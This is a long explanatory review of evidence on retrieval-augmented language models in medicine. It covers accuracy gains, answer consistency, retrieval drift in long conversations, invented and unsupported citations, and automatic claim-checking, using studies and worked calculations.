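Even a real gain may not show that a model can use medical evidence. In *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked seven open models to infer from a description of a seizure where in the brain it began. Their system retrieved similar cases labelled with the correct brain region, rather than guidelines. Retrieval combined with changes in the order of the options raised the scores of six models, but only one improved significantly on the strictest test.

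A simple program that copied the region from the most similar case, without using a language model, scored 55.7 out of 100. Its score fell to 50.4 when the researchers stopped it from using cases with identical descriptions, and to 49.0 when they also separated cases from the same publication. A retrieval system can therefore score well partly by finding a near-copy of the test question, which it couldn't do for a truly new patient.

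### What the pooled estimate means

Liu, McCoy and Wright (2025) statistically combined the results of earlier comparisons in a meta-analysis for the Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association. Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) quote its pooled effect as 1.35 in favour of retrieval (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.53) in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*.

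The figure of 1.35 makes more sense as an odds ratio than as a 35% increase in correct answers, which would raise a model's accuracy from 80% to an impossible 108%. The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. A model with 70% accuracy has odds of 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. Multiplying those odds by 1.35 gives 3.15, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 76%.

On that reading, the same effect would raise accuracy from 50% to 57%, but only from 90% to 92%. Wind and colleagues' average results correspond to odds ratios of about 1.1 for one-step retrieval and 1.5 for the multi-step system, so the pooled figure lies between them.

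An average like this is a poor guide to any particular system because it combines different collections, search methods, models and questions. Rewthamrongsris and colleagues note that the benefit varied considerably between clinical fields. The average also comes from early work in a fast-growing area. *Improving Large Language Model Applications in the Medical and Nursing Domains* (Miao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a review that searched for studies up to May 2025, included 67 studies.

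### Do better models gain less?

Retrieval generally improves accuracy less in models that already do well. In the radiology test, neither kind of retrieval significantly improved the six largest models as a group, but GPT-5 went from 85 to 92 correct answers, which suggests that some strong models can still benefit.

The weakest models don't always gain the most, because a model also has to use the evidence correctly. The smallest model in that test, Qwen 2.5-0.5B, gained only five right answers out of 104. *Enhancing Large Language Models for Improved Accuracy and Safety* (2025), an older study, found a similar pattern with a system called Med-RISE. In 2024, Med-RISE raised accuracy by 16.3 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 12.9 for GPT-4, but only 9.8 for ChatGLM-6B, which was much weaker than GPT-4.

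Med-RISE also reduced the share of answers with hallucinations by 11.8 to 18 percentage points. Besides retrieving sources, the system rewrote the question, summarized the evidence, split the answer into claims and removed those that the evidence didn't support. The results don't show how much each step contributed.

A small model with retrieval may still be worse than a larger model without it. Wada, Tanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-augmented generation elevates local LLM quality in radiology contrast media consultation*, tested this with 100 invented cases about contrast media, the substances that make blood vessels and organs easier to see on a scan. The small model was Llama 3.2-11B, which a hospital can run on its own computers. A radiologist found hallucinations in 8% of its answers without retrieval and in none with it.

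For example, the model first suggested a total dose of 5 to 10 mL for a three-year-old weighing 15 kg. With retrieval, it calculated a dose of 22.5 to 30 mL from the child's weight.

GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku also had no hallucinations, even without retrieval, and the radiologist ranked all three above the grounded Llama model on average. The main reason to choose the Llama model would be that it runs locally, which keeps patients' data inside the hospital. The cases were simpler than real ones, which may be why so many models had no hallucinations.

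The strongest recent evidence comes from Vollmer and colleagues, who asked five models 50 questions with and without retrieval from a German guideline on mouth cancer. With retrieval, each model received the five top-ranked passages. An AI judge found hallucinations in 42% of answers without retrieval and 4% with it, averaged across models. The judge also rated the answers' accuracy 0.64 points higher with retrieval, on a five-point scale.

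Accuracy rose significantly for the three weaker models (Mistral Small 3.2, Qwen3-Next-80B and GPT-OSS-120B), but the gains for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5 were small or not significant. Hallucinations fell consistently in all five models. One likely explanation is that a strong model can recommend the right treatment but still invent details, such as the strength of the guideline's recommendation. More than a third of the questions were about the strength of recommendations. Such an error may hardly affect a score for the whole answer, but it counts as a hallucination.

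The size of the fall is less certain, because the judges could probably tell which answers had used the guideline. Human experts guessed correctly 98.5% of the time, even after the researchers removed the citations. Vollmer and colleagues therefore relied more on the AI judge, which wasn't shown which condition produced each answer. But if experts could recognize the grounded answers from the text alone, a capable language model might too. The answers were also graded against the guideline, so the models without it were tested on a document they might never have seen.

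The study also made a limited comparison between a specialized clinical tool and a general model. The tool was a version of ChatGPT for clinicians, which the researchers built by uploading the guideline to OpenAI's service for custom chatbots. It scored 4.58 for accuracy, compared with 4.48 for GPT-5 with the researchers' own retrieval program, and the difference was not significant. Both ran on GPT-5, so the result suggests that the choice of retrieval software had little effect on accuracy when the model and the guideline were the same.

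A comparison between a commercial clinical search product and a general chatbot is harder to interpret, because the model, the documents and the instructions may all differ. If the chatbot scored higher, for example, it might simply have a better underlying model. Measuring the effect of the documents requires running the same model with and without them, as Vollmer and colleagues did.

### Outdated, retracted and unreliable sources

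Retrieval can make outdated advice look well supported. Vollmer and colleagues used a guideline from March 2021 as both the source and the answer key for paired tests they ran in July 2026. If new evidence had changed a recommendation by then, a model that repeated the old one would still have scored a point, and a model that gave the newer advice could have lost one. This matters little for testing whether models can use a document, but patients need current advice.

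A source is easiest to update when each fact is stored in one place. In the prescription system, the hospital can change a drug's dosage by editing one record. A collection of articles is harder to maintain because outdated advice may appear in hundreds of them. Med-RISE's developers planned to update its local collection once a year. To catch changes between updates, the system also searched about 200 approved medical websites and used those results when they conflicted with the collection. That rule helps when a guideline has changed, but it could also replace established advice with a newer, less reliable finding.

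Screening journals doesn't remove every bad paper. Med-RISE took research articles that were published in leading journals since 2015 and had at least 50 citations. *The Lancet*'s 2020 paper on hydroxychloroquine for Covid-19 would meet these criteria, although its authors retracted it within two weeks because they could no longer vouch for the data. Researchers have cited it many times, partly to discuss the scandal. A system needs to check separately for retractions, and to keep checking after it adds a paper.

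Open web search makes all these problems harder to control. In the tests by Nishisako and colleagues, Google results gave no clear benefit on questions that the official pages didn't cover. The web-searching chatbots in the heart-failure audit did worse than the others, though the audit compared different models, so search may not explain the difference.

Models often follow false evidence in the prompt, so someone has to remove fabricated and retracted material before it reaches the model.

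### When to expect a large gain

The net effect of retrieval depends on how many errors it corrects and how many it introduces. Suppose a model is wrong on a share e of questions without retrieval. If retrieval corrects a share f of those errors and spoils a share d of the right answers, then:

new error rate = e × (1 − f) + (1 − e) × d

Retrieval corrects an error only if the collection contains the missing fact, the search finds it, and the model uses it. If each of these happens 90% of the time, retrieval corrects about 73% of the errors, but at 60% each, it corrects only about 22%.

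The table applies the formula to three invented systems.

| System | Errors without retrieval | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Errors with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, complete and well-indexed source | 40% | 73% | 1% | 11% |
| Strong model, same source | 10% | 73% | 1% | 4% |
| Strong model, broad collection with poor search | 10% | 22% | 3% | 11% |

The prescription system resembles the first case because its questions were mostly about facts on a drug label, every drug in the test had an entry, and the lookup was exact. The Yale-led evaluation is closer to the third case because its passages were mostly irrelevant.

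As models get better, preserving their right answers matters more than correcting their errors. If a model is wrong on only 5% of questions, retrieval that corrected every error would still bring no net benefit if it also made one in 19 of the right answers wrong. For a strong model, leaving out a passage that is only loosely related to the question may therefore be safer than including it.

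## Does retrieval make answers more consistent?

Retrieval can make answers more or less consistent, and few studies have measured its net effect on medical questions. A model's answers should vary less when it gets the same passage every time, but rewording the question or having a longer conversation can change which passages it gets. In one test with a heart-disease guideline, the share of answers with unsupported content rose from 5% to 40% when the question followed ten earlier exchanges in the same chat.

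### How a passage can steady an answer

A model's answers vary most when several continuations have similar scores. A retrieved passage that contains the answer should raise the score of one of them.

In the ibuprofen example used earlier, the scores for 1,200 mg, 2,400 mg and 3,200 mg were 3, 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, these gave probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The chance that two people who ask the question get the same dose is the sum of the squared probabilities:

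0.665² + 0.245² + 0.090² ≈ 0.51

Suppose the system adds the drug's label to the prompt, and this raises the score of 1,200 mg from 3 to 6. The probability of that dose becomes 97.6%, and the chance that two people get the same dose rises to about 95%.

Retrieving the wrong passage can also make answers more consistent. If the search returns a passage about prescription doses, the score of 2,400 mg rises from 2 to 5, and the model gives that dose 86.7% of the time. Two people who ask the question then get the same answer about 77% of the time, more often than without retrieval, but that answer is usually wrong.

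If one person's search finds the label and the other's finds the prescription passage, they get the same dose only about 13% of the time, compared with 51% without retrieval. Retrieval's net effect on consistency therefore depends heavily on whether the search keeps returning the same passages.

### Why the passages change

Patients describe the same problem in different words. The question "Can I take Advil with my blood thinner?" shares no important words with any of the five passages in the earlier warfarin example, so a keyword search would probably miss them all. A vector search should do better, but it could still rank the passages differently depending on how the question is worded.

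Many chatbots also use the earlier conversation when they search, so two people who type the same question may get different passages.

Even the same question, asked in a new chat, can retrieve different passages. According to *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems* (2025), retrieval systems can give different results for the same input, often because of the vector search. Fast vector searches often examine only part of the collection, which makes such differences possible.

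### Repeated medical questions

Two studies of preventive antibiotics for dental patients come closest to comparing medical answers with and without retrieval. In *Accuracy of Large Language Models for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis in Dental Procedures*, Rewthamrongsris, Burapacheep and colleagues (2024) asked seven models 28 true-or-false questions five times each, without retrieval. In the 2025 study described earlier, Rewthamrongsris and colleagues asked ten models the same questions, again five times each, with retrieval from the American Heart Association's guideline.

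Three models appear in both studies. The 2024 paper doesn't give the share of questions on which all five answers matched, but both papers report how much accuracy varied between runs. The table shows this variation as a standard deviation in percentage points.

| Model | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.6 | 4.1 |

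The spread was smaller with retrieval for GPT-4o and larger for the other two models. All three differences were less than one question, and the models may have changed between the studies.

A model's accuracy can stay the same while its individual answers change. Without retrieval, Gemini 1.5 Pro got 22 questions right in every run when the prompt began with "You are an experienced dentist". Yet the 2024 paper describes right and wrong answers as random for every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

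With the dentist prompt and no retrieval, Claude got the same 20 questions right and the same 8 wrong in all five runs, so it was consistent on all 28. With the same prompt and retrieval, it was consistent on 27.

With retrieval, the ten models gave the same answer in all five runs on 79% to 96% of the questions, depending on the model and the prompt. With the dentist prompt, three models tied for the highest consistency, at 27 of 28 questions, but they differed widely in accuracy. The next table is calculated from their reported accuracy and consistency. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was right in 66 of 140 answers. Since its answers varied on only one question, it must have been right every time on 13 questions and once on another.

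| Model | Right all five times | Wrong all five times | Varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 23 | 4 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19 | 8 | 1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 | 14 | 1 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet got eight questions wrong every time with the guideline, the same number as without it, though they may not be the same eight. The researchers marked refusals as wrong, so some of the stable errors in the table may be refusals.

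The questions were worded identically in all five runs, so the search probably returned the same passages each time, and most of the variation probably came from how the models wrote their answers. The study doesn't show how consistent the models would be if someone reworded the questions.

Research on preoperative advice offers no direct comparison either. Ke, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation for 10 Large Language Models*, tested ten models on 14 surgical cases, with and without guidelines. They then ran only the best system, GPT-4 with 23 international guidelines, four more times at a temperature of 0.1. Two anaesthetists rated its reproducibility on a five-point scale. The study did not repeat the runs for GPT-4 alone, so those ratings can't show how retrieval affected reproducibility.

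*Anesthesiologists’ Assessment of the Correctness, Completeness, and Coherence of ChatGPT Answers* included repeated questions to GPT-4 without retrieval, some with varied prompts. Investigators rated the answers, and agreement between ratings was always below their preset threshold of 0.75, where 1 is perfect, though the confidence intervals were wide. Ke and colleagues used different questions and measures, so comparing the two studies wouldn't isolate the effect of retrieval.

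Vollmer and colleagues had a better design for testing consistency. They asked questions about mouth cancer three times, with and without a guideline. But their paper reports accuracy and hallucinations, not how often the three answers agreed.

Such comparisons seem to be rare. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 157 health-care retrieval studies, and repeatability is not among the evaluation methods they counted. In their letter about the antibiotics study, Mourão and Juliasse asked researchers to report repeated runs and tests with different prompts.

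### When the conversation changes the search

Jung, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested whether earlier conversation affects a grounded answer in *RAG in clinical practice*. Their system ran on OpenAI's gpt-5-mini and searched the European Society of Cardiology's 2024 guideline on chronic coronary syndromes (long-term disease of the heart's arteries). For each question, it retrieved the five passages of about 1,000 characters with the highest vector similarity.

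In the test question, an imagined patient who had had bypass surgery after a heart attack asked which antiplatelet drug (a drug that makes clots less likely) such patients should take for life, and how strongly the guideline recommends it. The patient also asked when doctors might consider dual therapy, which adds a second antiplatelet drug to aspirin.

To simulate a consultation, the researchers had another OpenAI model, o3, write 50 different questions on related topics, which their own system answered. They then asked the bypass question after 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 of these exchanges, 100 times at each length. GPT-5 judged whether the retrieved passages supported each answer.

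GPT-5 classified 5 of the 100 answers as hallucinations when there were no earlier exchanges, and 40 when there were ten. With 20 to 50 earlier exchanges, the number stayed between 37 and 44.

The answers also became less consistent in quality, even though the researchers had set the temperature to 0. With 5 hallucinations in 100 answers, two randomly chosen answers get the same verdict, hallucinated or not, about 90% of the time. With 40 hallucinations, this falls to about 52%, close to the 50% minimum for two categories.

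The table summarizes the two examples in the paper.

| | No earlier exchanges | After ten exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Example of a retrieved passage | Includes lifelong aspirin after bypass surgery | Covers patients with stents who also need an anticoagulant |
| Answer about lifelong treatment | Aspirin, 75–100 mg a day, Class I | The same |
| Answer about dual therapy | Possible for selected patients, with no grade | Possible for selected patients, "Class IIb, Level B" |
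| Verdict | Factual | Hallucination |

Class I is the strongest grade in European heart guidelines, and Class IIb means doctors may consider the treatment. The second answer also rated a year of dual therapy after a heart attack Class I. GPT-5 flagged both grades for dual therapy because the retrieved text didn't include them.

Jung and colleagues blame retrieval drift. Their system included the earlier conversation in its search, which pulled the results towards earlier topics and away from the new question.

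A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that each embedding has only two numbers and that the bypass question has the embedding (1, 0). A passage about bypass surgery has (0.96, 0.28), and one about stents has (0.6, 0.8). The question's similarity is 0.96 to the bypass passage and 0.60 to the stent passage, so the bypass passage ranks first.

Now suppose the earlier conversation was about stents and its embedding is (0, 1). A search that weights the question and the conversation equally uses the vector (0.71, 0.71). That vector's similarity is 0.88 to the bypass passage and 0.99 to the stent passage, so the stent passage now ranks first, although the question hasn't changed.

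As a fix, Jung and colleagues propose keeping the conversation separate from the retrieved documents and searching with only the latest question. They also recommend checking each answer against the source, and checking doses and recommendation grades against a structured database. They didn't test any of these measures.

Searching with only the latest question should work for the bypass question, which makes sense on its own. But a patient might ask "How long do I have to take it?", which doesn't name the drug. The system would need to rewrite that question to name the drug before searching, and the rewriting could introduce errors.

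### How strong is the evidence for drift?

The rise from 5% to 40% is far too large to be due to chance in 100 repeats. But every repeat used the same question, simulated conversation and system, so the repeats don't show how often drift would affect other questions.

The rise could also be exaggerated because GPT-5 checked each answer against the retrieved passages rather than the whole guideline. If the search returned only passages about stents, a statement that patients should take aspirin for life after bypass surgery would count as a hallucination, even though it is true and appears elsewhere in the guideline. A worse search can therefore raise the measured rate without making the answers less accurate.

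This may have happened in the paper's example. Jung and colleagues describe the recommendation class in the second answer as incorrect, but GPT-5 flagged it only as missing from the supplied text. The European society's separate guideline on acute coronary syndromes gives Class I to a year of dual therapy after a heart attack, so at least one of the two grades was probably right. The 40% is therefore better evidence that answers were unfaithful to the supplied text than that they were false. An automated judge may also give different verdicts on the same answer, which would add to the apparent variation.

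The evidence that the search caused the rise is also incomplete. The conversation went to both the search and the model that wrote the answers, so it could have affected the writing directly. In the example, GPT-5 still found the aspirin recommendation in the supplied text, so the search had retrieved at least some of the relevant material.

The experiment also didn't test the model without retrieval. A long conversation might have made its answers worse even if it had never searched, so the result doesn't show that retrieval makes answers less consistent. Still, a system that passes a test of single questions can do much worse on the same question later in a chat. A doctor who has already received several correct answers may be less likely to check the later one.

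### When rewording changes the search

The best evidence on rewording comes from general questions, not medical ones. Ganesh and colleagues also tested retrieval on two sets of questions built from Wikipedia. A program reworded each question, and BM25, the word-matching method, searched Wikipedia with each version.

Retrieval reduced errors overall, and the models began to answer many questions correctly however they were worded. But many stable errors became unstable, so the models now gave different answers to different versions of the same question. A smaller number of unstable answers became stable errors.

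Ganesh and colleagues traced much of this instability to the search. When answers varied, the different wordings had retrieved different documents significantly more often than when answers were stable. This is a correlation, and some questions may be hard for both the search and the model. The researchers also didn't check that the automatic rewordings kept the original meaning.

Retrieval can make a model's answers more accurate but less consistent. For example, a model might give the same wrong answer to all ten versions of a question without retrieval, but the right answer to six of them with it.

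Vector search can be unstable as well. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), by researchers at Capital One and the University of Maryland, measured how much the results of a vector search changed when another model reworded general questions. The measure was the Jaccard similarity:

overlap = documents found by both wordings / documents found by either wording

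If two wordings of a question each retrieve five documents and share three, they retrieve seven different documents between them, so the overlap is 3/7, or 43%. Average overlap ranged from 27% to 52% across six sets of questions, so two wordings typically shared about 2 to 3.5 of their five documents.

The researchers then compared Llama-3.1-8B's answers when each wording had its own search and when all wordings received the same documents. An AI judge assessed whether the answers gave the same information. The table shows four of the six sets.

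| Question set | Document overlap | Agreement, separate searches | Agreement, same documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 32.5% | 77.8% | 88.5% |
| HotpotQA | 46.0% | 62.5% | 71.9% |
| MuSiQue | 36.6% | 48.2% | 69.7% |
| Natural Questions | 38.9% | 53.2% | 68.2% |

Across all six sets, giving the model the same documents each time removed between a quarter and a half of the disagreement. The rest remained even though the model always chose its most probable token. Better search could therefore remove only part of the disagreement for this model, which is small and dates from 2024.

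The paper also describes training the model to give similar answers to different wordings of a question, which improved consistency without reducing accuracy. The training also rewarded accuracy for short answers, but for long answers it rewarded only similarity, which could encourage a model to repeat the same error.

### Consistent answers from an outdated source

A grounded system can become perfectly consistent by always repeating outdated advice. For example, the American Heart Association's 2007 guideline included clindamycin as a preventive antibiotic option for dental patients allergic to penicillin. The 2021 version stopped recommending it because even a single dose can lead to a severe and sometimes fatal bowel infection, and added doxycycline as an option for these patients.

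Suppose someone asks a model ten times, without retrieval, which drug to give a patient who can't take penicillin. It suggests doxycycline six times and clindamycin four times. A clinic then connects the model to a document collection that still contains the 2007 guideline, and the model suggests clindamycin all ten times. Pairwise agreement, the share of pairs of answers that match, rises from 47% to 100%, but the number of answers that follow current advice falls from six to zero.

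Asking the question again would no longer reveal the error, and a citation to a real guideline could make the wrong answer more convincing than an unsupported guess.

### Separating variation in search from variation in writing

A study could measure the two sources of variation by asking the same reworded medical questions under three conditions.

| Condition | Passages the model receives | What the agreement reflects |
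|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | None | The model's own consistency |
| Fixed passages | The same for every wording | How consistently it writes from the same evidence |
| Separate searches | Those found with each wording | The consistency of the whole system |

The net effect of retrieval on agreement is then:

separate searches − no retrieval = (fixed passages − no retrieval) + (separate searches − fixed passages)

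The first bracket measures how much agreement rises when the model gets the same passage every time, and the second measures how much agreement changes when the passages vary. In the Capital One and Maryland experiments, varying the passages lowered agreement by 9 to 22 percentage points. Retrieval made those answers more consistent only if a constant passage raised agreement by more than that. The researchers didn't report a condition without retrieval, so we can't tell whether it did.

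Repeating each exact wording several times would show how much the answers vary without rewording. Recording the retrieved passages would show whether they also changed between repeats.

A study of conversations could separately vary whether the search and the writing model receive the earlier exchanges. If the answer to the bypass question was wrong only when the search used those exchanges, that would confirm retrieval drift. If it was also wrong when only the writing model received them, searching with the latest question alone wouldn't be enough to prevent the error.

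Physicians would also need to check the answers against the full current guideline to distinguish false or outdated statements from true ones for which the search found no supporting text.

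## Do citations and automatic claim checks catch the errors that remain?

Citations and automatic checks catch some errors that remain in medical answers but miss many others. Several chatbots no longer invent sources when they can search the web. However, in September 2026 the cited pages supported only about 57% of the cited statements in Google's AI-written health summaries. In a test on heart guidelines, an automatic checker was wrong about half the claims it flagged, and some of its corrections turned true statements into false ones.

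### Three ways a citation can fail

*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. The invented examples in the table show how a citation about ibuprofen could fail in each of these ways.

| Failure | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| The work doesn't exist | The answer gives the correct limit of 1,200 mg a day and cites an invented article | Search for the title |
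| The work doesn't support the claim | The answer gives a limit of 2,400 mg and cites a label that says 1,200 mg | Read the relevant passage |
| The work is unreliable | The answer gives a limit of 2,400 mg and cites a shop's blog that says the same | Check who wrote it, when, and on what evidence |

As the first example shows, a claim can be true even if its citation is worthless.

Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) describes SourceCheckup, a program that a Stanford team used in early 2024 to measure the first two failures. The team asked five models 1,200 medical questions, split the answers into statements, and had GPT-4 compare each statement with the sources provided. GPT-4 agreed with the consensus of physicians more often than the physicians agreed with one another.

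Four of the five models often gave web addresses that didn't work. GPT-4 with web search avoided that problem, but up to 30% of its statements had no support in the sources it cited, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. For example, it recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current one way through the heart, but cited a source that covered only biphasic ones, which send it both ways. On questions based on a Reddit medical forum, only 30% of its answers were fully supported.

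### How often chatbots invent sources

Without web search, newer models still invent references. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* (Seifi and Seyfi, 2026) tested three models in March 2026 with web search switched off. Seifi and Seyfi asked each model for ten references on each of ten topics in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain conditions, and told it not to fabricate anything. Of the 300 references, 85 (28.3%) didn't exist and another 80 contained errors. DeepSeek-V3 invented 8% of its references, GPT-5.3 27% and Grok-4 50%.

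A missing identifier, such as a DOI (a permanent code for a publication), was a warning sign. The models omitted identifiers from 54% of the invented references and 26% of the others. But three invented references had working identifiers, so a link that opens doesn't prove the reference is genuine.

Grok 4 did much better in an earlier test that didn't switch off web search. *Trust, truth and transparency* (Sidhu, Selvamogan and Boddy, 2026) checked 1,249 references that nine chatbot versions gave in August 2025 when asked six questions about surgery. Five versions, including Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two from Perplexity, invented none. Grok 3 invented 34% of its references, and DeepSeek's "DeepThink" mode invented 25%. Web search probably explains much of the difference between Grok 4's two results, but sources on common operations may also be easier to find than sources on neurocritical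 care.

*Examining Artificial Intelligence Chatbots’ Responses in Providing Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Information* also found no invented links, although some real ones had stopped working.

Chatbots with web search can still get the details of a reference wrong. Pastucha, Skarżyński and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Accuracy in Large Language Model Chatbots*, checked 1,947 references that versions of ChatGPT and Gemini gave for guidelines on ear, nose and throat conditions. The best performer, ChatGPT-4.1 with web search, got 51% right. Common errors included wrong authors and DOIs, and one wrong digit in a DOI can send the reader to a different paper.

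The references also varied from day to day. Pastucha and colleagues based each of their 25 questions on a well-known guideline paper and asked each question on three consecutive days. The chatbot cited the paper behind the question on all three days for only 4% to 20% of the questions, depending on the chatbot version.

Some answers have no citations to check. *Sources of Truth (2026)*, an audit of answers about mental health, found none in 14.5% of ChatGPT's answers, 7.1% of Google's AI Overviews and 0.3% of Perplexity's answers.

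### How often real sources support the claims

Claims often cite real sources that don't contain them. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does the Citation Matter?* using AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's Gemini model writes above search results. In September 2026 they entered 3,611 questions from HealthBench into Google, which produced an overview for 96.4% of them. They then used a program called HallOumi to compare the statements in the overviews with the cited pages.

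After correcting for HallOumi's errors, the researchers estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of cited statements. One overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which none of the cited pages advised. Factual claims without a citation made up 20.8% of all statements. Overviews with no citations were more common for high-risk questions (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%).

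The 56.7% is approximate because the researchers measured HallOumi's errors on only 100 statements. Human judgments matched the program's on 81 of them, and in most of the other cases people found support that the program had missed. HealthBench questions can also be longer and more detailed than ordinary search queries.

An unsupported statement may still be true, since Gemini may have learned it in training. Agnoli and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against HealthBench's criteria and found that accuracy was unrelated to how many statements had support. Counting supported statements is therefore a poor way to identify accurate overviews.

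### How reliable the sources are

AI Overviews often cite weaker sources than the ordinary search results below them. They cited only 44.4% of the pages in Google's top five results and relied more on commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline. Their sources scored lower on four of six credibility criteria. These criteria include naming authors and disclosing funding, so a low score doesn't prove that a page is wrong.

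Microsoft's Copilot relied heavily on poor sources when answering questions about dietary supplements. *Evaluating the Reliability and Accuracy of an AI-Powered Search Engine* classified 72.7% of Copilot's 3,081 links as unverified, a group that included blogs, shops and social media. The "verified" group included manufacturers' websites and Wikipedia, so less than 27.3% of the links were to authoritative sources.

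Different versions of one chatbot can also cite sources of very different quality. In the study by Sidhu and colleagues, three clinicians rated ChatGPT-5's sources 2.39 out of 5 on average, and those of its "Think" version about 4.5. ChatGPT-5 cited Wikipedia 11 times in six answers. Grok 3 invented a third of its references, but its genuine sources averaged 4.28, so a reference list that includes good journals may also contain fabrications.

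### Requiring a citation for every claim

Developers can instruct a model to support every claim with a quotation, which saves the reader from searching a long document. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 222 questions and sections of four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. The models had to copy a supporting quote word for word after each claim. A program checked whether the quote was genuine, and an AI judge decided whether it supported the whole claim.

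| Model | Claims with a genuine quote | Claims that the quote fully supports | Claims with full support after a search for better quotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

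Most models could copy quotes accurately, but the quotes often covered only part of the claim. For example, a model might write that adults should take no more than 1,200 mg of ibuprofen a day and take it with food, but quote only the sentence about the dose.

The quotes Claude Opus 5 gave fully supported 37.1% of its claims. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotes, that share rose to 85.1%, so its main fault was incomplete quotation rather than hallucination. The researchers had generated the questions from the guidelines, so the sources were more likely to contain the answers than they would be in practice.

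Smaller models may not follow an instruction to cite sources. Pawlik and Deniziak (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Medical AI Through Citation Enforced Prompting in RAG Systems*, gave six open models textbook passages and 500 exam questions from MedQA. Even when the prompt required a source for every claim, 87% to 88% of the sentences from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 counted as unsupported. Some models mixed cited evidence with what they had learned in training, or invented citations.

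Those percentages probably overstate the problem, because the scoring program compared sequences of letters rather than meaning. The study therefore doesn't show how many sentences were false, or that requiring citations made the answers more truthful.

### How verify-and-revise works

A verify-and-revise system checks each claim in an answer and rewrites those that its sources contradict. Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, tested one on medical questions, mostly about cancer, and first described it in a 2025 preprint. For the ibuprofen question, such a system would work as follows:

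1. A model writes an answer: "A healthy adult can take up to 2,400 mg a day without seeing a doctor. Taking it with food may reduce stomach upset."
2. A model splits the answer into claims, one about the limit and one about food.
3. The system searches its sources for passages about each claim, and finds the limit of 1,200 mg on the drug's label.
4. A verifier, which is usually another call to a language model, compares each claim with the passages. It refutes the claim about the limit and accepts the one about food.
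5. A model rewrites the refuted claim, and the system checks the result again, usually up to a fixed number of times.

In Vladika and colleagues' system, GPT-4o did all the writing and checking. It received guideline passages before writing its first answer, so the checks targeted errors that remained after ordinary retrieval. Medical experts assessed the results on four sets of questions.

| Question set | Wrong claims caught | Flagged claims that were wrong | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
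|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, used to tune the system | 78% | 66% | 20% | 8% |
| Prostate and breast cancer | 47% | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Real patients' cases from a cancer hospital | 46% | 85% | 50% | 7.5% |
| Neurology | 52% | 86% | 7.7% | 3% |

The system missed about half of the wrong claims on the three sets the researchers hadn't used for tuning. The hallucination detection rate of up to 80% in the paper's abstract comes from a different model, MedGemma 27B, on the tuning set. The full process also used about ten times as many tokens as writing the first answer.

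Asking GPT-4o to criticize and revise its own answer is simpler than claim checking, and it improved the model's score more on a separate test of how well answers follow guidelines. It raised the score from 25.4 to 28.3, while claim checking raised it to 26.5. As with HealthBench, a higher score on this test doesn't necessarily mean fewer false claims.

### The cardiology-guideline study

Vladika and colleagues measured how often the system's verdicts were right, but they didn't repeat the whole process to see how much the results varied. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) did so in November 2026, in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*. They used 160 questions on four European Society of Cardiology guidelines: 100 about patients based on published case reports, and 60 about facts such as thresholds.

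GPT-5.4 answered each question without seeing the guidelines, and the cheaper GPT-4.1-mini split the answer into claims and checked them. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the refuted claims, in up to three rounds of correction. The researchers tried four ways of retrieving the evidence and ran each one three times on all 160 questions, which produced 1,920 final answers.

In the first round of checks, the verifier flagged 606 claims as contradicting the guidelines. The researchers audited all of them and judged only 284 to be true hallucinations, which a practising internist confirmed. Of the other flags, 235 were the verifier's mistakes, 50 were on claims that another source supported, and 37 were on claims that followed a different version of a guideline. Some of those 37 claims could still be outdated advice.

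Many of the 284 errors were repeats, and there were 59 distinct errors. The table compares the four retrieval designs. The share caught in one run is an average over the three runs.

| Retrieval design | Claims flagged | Flags that were true hallucinations | Of the 59 errors, caught in one run | Caught in at least one of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large passages | 141 | 44.7% | 35.6% | 71% |
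| Small passages | 154 | 46.8% | 37.9% | 71% |
| Small passages, relevant guideline only | 157 | 45.2% | 37.9% | 73% |
| Small passages, relevant section only | 154 | 50.6% | 41.2% | 80% |

Searching only the relevant section worked best, but the researchers knew which sections their questions came from. A real system would have to identify the section from the question.

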